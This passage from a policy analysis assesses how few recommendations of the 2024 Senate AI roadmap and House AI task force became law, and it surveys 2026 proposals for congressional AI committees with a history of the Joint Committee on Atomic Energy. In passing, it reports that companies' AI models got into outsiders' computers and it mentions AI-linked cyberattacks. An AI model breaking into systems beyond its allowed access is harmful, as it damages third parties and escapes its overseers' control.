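| Legislate on sexual images of children and other harmful deepfakes | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Yes, private parties | No; the sponsors were outsiders responding to an earlier case | Yes | No |
| Define artificial general intelligence and estimate how likely it is | AI Futures Steering Committee, NDAA for fiscal 2026 | Yes, the Pentagon | Possibly, through Senator Rounds | Yes | Doubtful |
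| Create and fund a national pool of AI research resources | None; the National Science Foundation runs a pilot without a statute of its own | – | – | No | No |

The second case is the hardest to decide. Mike Rounds, one of the four senators who wrote the roadmap, chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, and the steering committee is in the cyberspace part of the act, so he was well placed to carry the idea from the roadmap into the act. But the steering committee serves the Pentagon's planning, while the roadmap was about national policy, and a chair's position is weak evidence of who wrote a provision.

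At least four more of the Senate group's 85 recommendations pass the loose test. They concern reports on autonomous weapons, AI for military logistics and maintenance, AI in cyber operations, and AI research across the civilian agencies. The NDAAs cover the first two, and the reconciliation law put some money into the other two. That brings the total to at least six of 85, or 7 percent. Under the strict test the rate is zero, or 1 percent counting the steering committee.

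The House task force's recommendations do worse. Two of the 89 (2 percent) pass the loose test, and none passes the strict test. One of the two is about deepfakes, and the other calls for more AI training at the Defense Department, which passes because the fiscal 2026 act adds AI to cybersecurity training.

Both loose rates are minimums. The fiscal 2026 NDAA alone runs to more than 3,000 pages, according to MeriTalk, and checking every section against all 174 recommendations would probably turn up more matches. Even doubled, the rates would be only 14 and 4 percent. At about the same age, the climate panel had reached at least 42 percent and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 30.5 percent, under counts about as generous as the loose rule.

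It might be fairer to exclude the 32 Senate recommendations that asked only for study or stated a principle, because a committee can follow many of those without passing a law. Excluding them also removes the steering committee and the weapons reports from the numerator, leaving four of 53, about 8 percent. So counting recommendations that never needed a statute doesn't explain the low rate.

The group's eight proposals for private duties did slightly better than the rest because a law now covers the same point as the one on deepfakes. The numbers are so small that this one popular bill accounts for the whole difference.

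### How well the AI panels fit the past

The AI panels' lack of power to report bills probably mattered little. The standing committees could report AI bills throughout, yet produced only one stand-alone AI law. Bills from a House panel with reporting authority would still have faced the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium, or the senators who objected to the safety bills in September.

The reliance on larger bills closely fits the historical pattern. Five of the Senate roadmap's six loose matches became law inside the NDAA or the reconciliation law, and as with the earlier defense panels, the result was mostly instructions to the Pentagon. Attaching a measure to a larger bill did not guarantee its passage, however. Supporters of preemption had the president's backing and two bills that Congress was bound to pass, but they lost both times because too many members of both parties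 objected to the proposal itself.

Both panels stopped work at about the time they reported, but Lieu and Obernolte returned with a bill 16 months later, and Rounds became a subcommittee chair. In earlier cases, members who stayed in useful positions could make up for the loss of the panel, and the AI panels have plenty of such members. A lack of people to promote the recommendations therefore doesn't easily explain why little has passed so far.

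The change of party control in January 2025 mattered more. Republicans took the Senate, and Schumer lost control of its schedule less than eight months after publishing the roadmap. Axios (2024) had reported a week after the election that AI negotiations were likely to be pared back, because Republicans had little reason to strike deals before they took over. Trump also revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. But the Senate group did not lose all its influence, since Rounds and Todd Young moved into the majority. The change also can't explain what happened in the House, which Republicans ran both before and after.

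The Senate roadmap's general wording drew fair criticism in 2024, but it looks less important now. The American Leadership in AI Act turned many of the House task force's ideas into statutory text, including dollar amounts and expiry dates, and left out most of the subjects on which companies and their critics disagree. The bill still stalled in the seven months after its introduction, which suggests that drafting was not the main obstacle.

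Demand from outside Congress had been the best single explanation for why some recommendations succeed. In September 2026 there was a great deal of it, but three months later there was still no law. This is the part of the record that least fits earlier cases. Opposition from the president and his party's senators may have outweighed the demand, as it could in the past. It's also possible that alarm about AI did not unite members behind one kind of law the way the September 11 attacks and the year 2000 deadline had. In 2026 even people who were frightened of AI disagreed about whether to slow its development, license it, make companies liable or rely on companies' promises.

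### What is new about AI

The co-chairs, Lieu and Obernolte, departed from the usual pattern by returning with a single bill meant to carry their panel's agreement forward. Members of the 2011 cybersecurity task force also continued their work, but mostly through separate committee bills. The co-chairs' bill has kept the AI task force's proposals in circulation long after most reports would have been forgotten, but Congress has not enacted them so far.

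AI also changes faster than the subjects of earlier congressional panels. The problems of food additive safety and computer dates looked much the same when Congress legislated as when its panels had studied them. The House task force's incremental approach works only if Congress passes the first law before the evidence behind it is out of date. The co-chairs' bill, introduced in April, would support voluntary tracking of AI security flaws and incidents, which seemed a sensible first step at the time. By September it seemed rather small, because companies were disclosing that their own models had got into outsiders' computers and lawmakers were debating whether to restrict AI development itself.

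Fast change in AI can also help a proposal, since each new incident gives sponsors another chance to pass it. But the 2024 recommendations become less useful the longer Congress takes to act on them. If Congress passes a major AI law in 2028, the law may well cover subjects that neither panel wrote much about, and the panels' scores would stay low even though Congress had acted.

The executive branch has also acted in place of Congress more than it did in most of the earlier cases. Trump used an order against state laws and an accord on company safety, each of which took days or weeks, while a statute takes months. An accord can reduce the pressure on Congress to act, because members can say something is already in place. But a later president can drop it, or the companies can stop complying, without a vote.

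### Whether it is too early to judge

Less than three years have passed since the House task force was formed. The 2011 cybersecurity task force had not led to any law at that point either, though five followed within the year. The first law from Delaney's food committee took four years.

Those cases are a good reason not to write off the AI roadmaps, but they are weaker evidence that the roadmaps will succeed. For panels that could not report bills, eight of the 13 gaps between panel and law listed earlier were 16 months or less, and the other five were at least three and a half years. It is too late for the AI panels to match the shorter gaps, which usually depended on a deadline or broad agreement. Among the slower cases, the cybersecurity bills had passed the House twice by the time the cybersecurity task force was as old as the AI task force is now. The AI co-chairs' package has not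 passed either chamber.

Congress has come closest to such progress on narrower subjects. The Senate has passed the DEFIANCE Act, and in June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbot companies to tell minors that they are talking to a machine. The KIDS Act would partly fulfill the Senate group's proposal on children's safety. Each bill still needs the other chamber's approval before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

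## Proposals for a congressional committee on AI

Democrats will take control of both chambers when the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and several of them want a new committee for AI. They have proposed a Senate committee, a House committee, and a joint committee. The plans give few details, and it is mostly unclear whether the new committee could report bills, which neither of the 2024 panels could do.

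### A Senate select committee

In September 2026 Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders to support a bipartisan select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress. In *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, his office linked the request to the resignation that month of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had warned about the race to build self-improving AI. Gallego wanted the parties to share the committee's leadership and seats. The committee would have subpoena power, hold hearings on national security, and study AI's effects on areas from jobs to elections.

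The committee would mainly produce "actionable legislative recommendations". In the announcement, Gallego did not mention a power to report bills or give an end date. If the committee's job is to recommend, the standing committees would presumably still report the bills. That would make it much like the House's 1950 committee on chemicals in food.

Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, also called for a bipartisan Senate select committee that month. According to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, he thought Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy. The 2024 Senate roadmap had left coordination to the committees themselves.

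The idea then became part of a leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on November 12 that he would run against Chuck Schumer for majority leader. A week later, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men, asking them to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He said it could "complement" the other committees and keep attention on the subject, but he did not specify its powers or how long it would last. He also hoped it would make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI, which may not help it win Republican votes.

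The Associated Press reported on November 20, in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), that Senate Democrats were debating how best to set guardrails on AI quickly. They will need some Republican support. Hickenlooper put their likely total at no more than 56 seats, at least four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on a resolution creating a committee.

### A House select committee

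Bill Foster and Ted Lieu are leading the push in the House for an AI committee. Both have led AI task forces, but the committee they propose would have subpoena power. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Politico report that House Democrats had begun preparing for the committee by September and that Hakeem Jeffries, now the Speaker-designate, was open to it. The account does not cover whether the committee could report bills or how long it would last.

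Foster told Politico that "we can't repeat Republicans' mistake of letting Congress sit on the sidelines". House Democrats can create the committee without Republican votes because it needs only a simple majority. They could include it in the rules the House adopts at the start of a Congress, as they did with the climate and modernization committees in 2019. The AI committee would expire in January 2029 unless the next House renewed it.

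The two chambers' different rules have affected such plans before. In May 2021, Senate Republicans blocked a bill to create an independent commission on the January 6 attack on the Capitol. A month later, the House set up its own select committee, almost entirely with Democratic votes.

### A joint committee

In November 2026, the Center for American Progress argued in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* for a temporary committee drawn from both chambers. It was concerned about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI, and considered the danger urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

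Van Hollen also proposed a bipartisan joint committee, in a reply to Hickenlooper on November 23. It would develop legislation with advice from a range of experts, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Van Hollen argued that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, and he wanted those committees to do more oversight. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until 1995.

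Under his plan, the Senate would immediately take up urgent bipartisan legislation, including mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, without waiting for the new committee. Congress would work on longer-term rules in the meantime. Giella's account of the plan gives no end date for the joint committee and does not cover whether it could report bills.

Both chambers would have to agree to create a joint committee, and the president could veto the bill if they did so by statute. The committee's powers would depend on the text they agreed on, and Congress has occasionally granted broad ones. In 2011 it let a 12-member joint select committee send both chambers a deficit-cutting bill that neither chamber could amend and the Senate could pass by simple majority. The committee could not agree on a bill and gave up that November. Congress created two more joint select committees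 in 2018, on pensions and on the budget process, and neither agreed on a bill.

The table compares four of the AI proposals. A dash marks a point that the supporters' announcement or letter, or the news account of their plan, did not cover.

| Proposal | Powers mentioned | Can it report bills? | How long? | Place beside existing committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego: Senate select committee | Subpoenas, recommendations | – | From January 2027, with no end date | – |
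| Hickenlooper: Senate select committee | "Power and resources" | – | – | Would "complement" them |
| Foster and Lieu: House select committee | Subpoenas | – | – | – |
| Van Hollen: joint committee | Developing legislation | – | – | They would do more oversight too |

### What the existing committees object to

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the 2024 House task force, tried to get a select committee on AI in early 2025. In Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025), he said that the existing policy committees were resisting because they thought he wanted to take their jurisdiction. He said he didn't mind if the House sent the select committee's bills to two or three other committees, because "we just need a nucleus to get it launched". The House did not create the committee.

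Democrats may have the same problem. LaCasse notes that Foster and Lieu could struggle to win over Democrats who sit on committees that already oversee AI, and some of those members will be chairs in January.

Obernolte's answer meets the objection. If every bill still goes to the committees of jurisdiction, their chairs lose no authority, and they can block anything the select committee drafts. Nancy Pelosi accepted a similar bargain for the House's global warming committee in 2007. The concession makes a select committee easier to create but leaves it with little more formal power over bills than a task force has.

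A second objection is that existing committees are already doing the work. In September, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI's chief executive that a Homeland Security subcommittee planned to investigate the company's role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and sent him 16 questions. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) also lists a House Judiciary subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name.

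*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that lawmakers have promised for 2027. Many entries from late November concern whether Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, complied with export controls. Three House committees, including the select committee on China, had arranged to jointly interview its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 1. A select committee can evidently share an investigation with standing committees, at least when members of both parties want answers.

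Schumer prefers to work through the existing committees rather than create a new one. His spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming Democratic committee chairs so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. In June, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Republican, had similarly said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte.

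Van Hollen argues for change because "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. A new committee would not necessarily be faster, since it would have to choose members and hire staff before it could do much. It could also give reluctant members a reason to postpone votes until it reports. It would have an advantage on questions that no existing committee is responsible for, such as how testing rules, export controls and liability should fit together.

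### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once gave a single committee control of legislation on a new technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which the Senate's special committee had reported, created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Nine senators and nine representatives served on it, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party, and it had no end date.

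Both chambers sent the committee every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy. Its senators reported bills to the Senate and its representatives reported them to the House, usually with the same text, so Congress avoided much of the bargaining that normally follows when each chamber writes its own bill. No other joint committee in modern times has had standing power to report legislation. The act also required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", whereas most committees have to ask an agency for information and may not know what to ask for.

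The committee produced a good deal of binding law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which it largely wrote, let private companies own and run nuclear reactors, but only with a government license. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, named after two of the committee's members, required reactor operators to carry private accident insurance, promised up to $500 million in government coverage on top of that, and capped the companies' liability at the total. A 1964 law let companies own reactor fuel, which the government had monopolized since 1946.

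The committee's record was partly due to circumstances. In 1946 nuclear technology belonged to the government and much of it was secret, so few other committees had a strong claim to oversee it. The Cold War also gave both parties a reason to agree.

Critics charged that the committee became too close to the agency and the industry it oversaw. The 1954 act had given the Atomic Energy Commission the potentially conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. The joint committee oversaw both and badly wanted reactors built. Because it handled all the legislation, members more worried about safety had nowhere else in Congress to take a bill.

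The committee sometimes opposed the commission. In 1956 the commission approved construction of a reactor near Detroit despite its safety advisers' doubts and kept their report from the public. Clinton Anderson, the committee's chair, objected strongly. The next year Congress required the commission to publish its advisers' reports on reactors and hold public hearings on license applications. By about 1970, when scientists and environmental groups were questioning radiation limits and emergency cooling systems, the committee's leaders were mostly defending the commission.

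In 1974 Congress passed a bill, handled by committees other than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that split the Atomic Energy Commission in two and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By then nuclear power had become an environmental and energy issue that several standing committees wanted to handle, and some of the joint committee's most senior members had retired. In January 1977 the House took away the joint committee's power over bills and divided the subject among standing committees. The Senate reassigned its share the next month, and a law formally abolished the joint committee that September.

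An AI committee with this much power would be harder to create, because many committees already handle parts of the subject and private companies own the technology. Its members might also be at greater risk of getting too close to the industry, since they would depend on the companies for much of their information. A committee that expires after two years would give members less time to form those ties, but also less time to learn the subject.

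### The party commission and the AI caucus

Jeffries announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy in December 2025, when his party was in the minority. Lieu leads it with Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, are co-chairs because they hold those posts, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*. All House Democrats could take part, and the commission was to meet throughout 2026.

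A party commission cannot issue subpoenas or report bills. Lieu told Axios in January 2026 that the commission was focused on getting a federal AI standard through Congress. In June it rejected the draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Lieu said the commission's statement "only speaks for itself" and did not represent the party's leaders or other House Democrats, according to the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*. He also promised Jeffries a framework for AI legislation by the end of the year.

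The commission's advantage is that two of its members, Lofgren and Pallone, are in line to chair their committees in January. Those committees would probably handle most of its framework, so they could take it up there without a new panel. The 2011 cybersecurity task force also benefited when its members became chairs, though that took more than three years.

The commission has also faced a charge similar to the one against the atomic energy committee. Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) ranked its leaders among the House Democrats with the deepest ties to the technology industry. Jeffries had said the commission would develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community" as well as with the committees of jurisdiction.

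The House AI caucus of November 2026 has even less formal power. Such a caucus is a voluntary group of members, and the House does not give it its own budget or staff.
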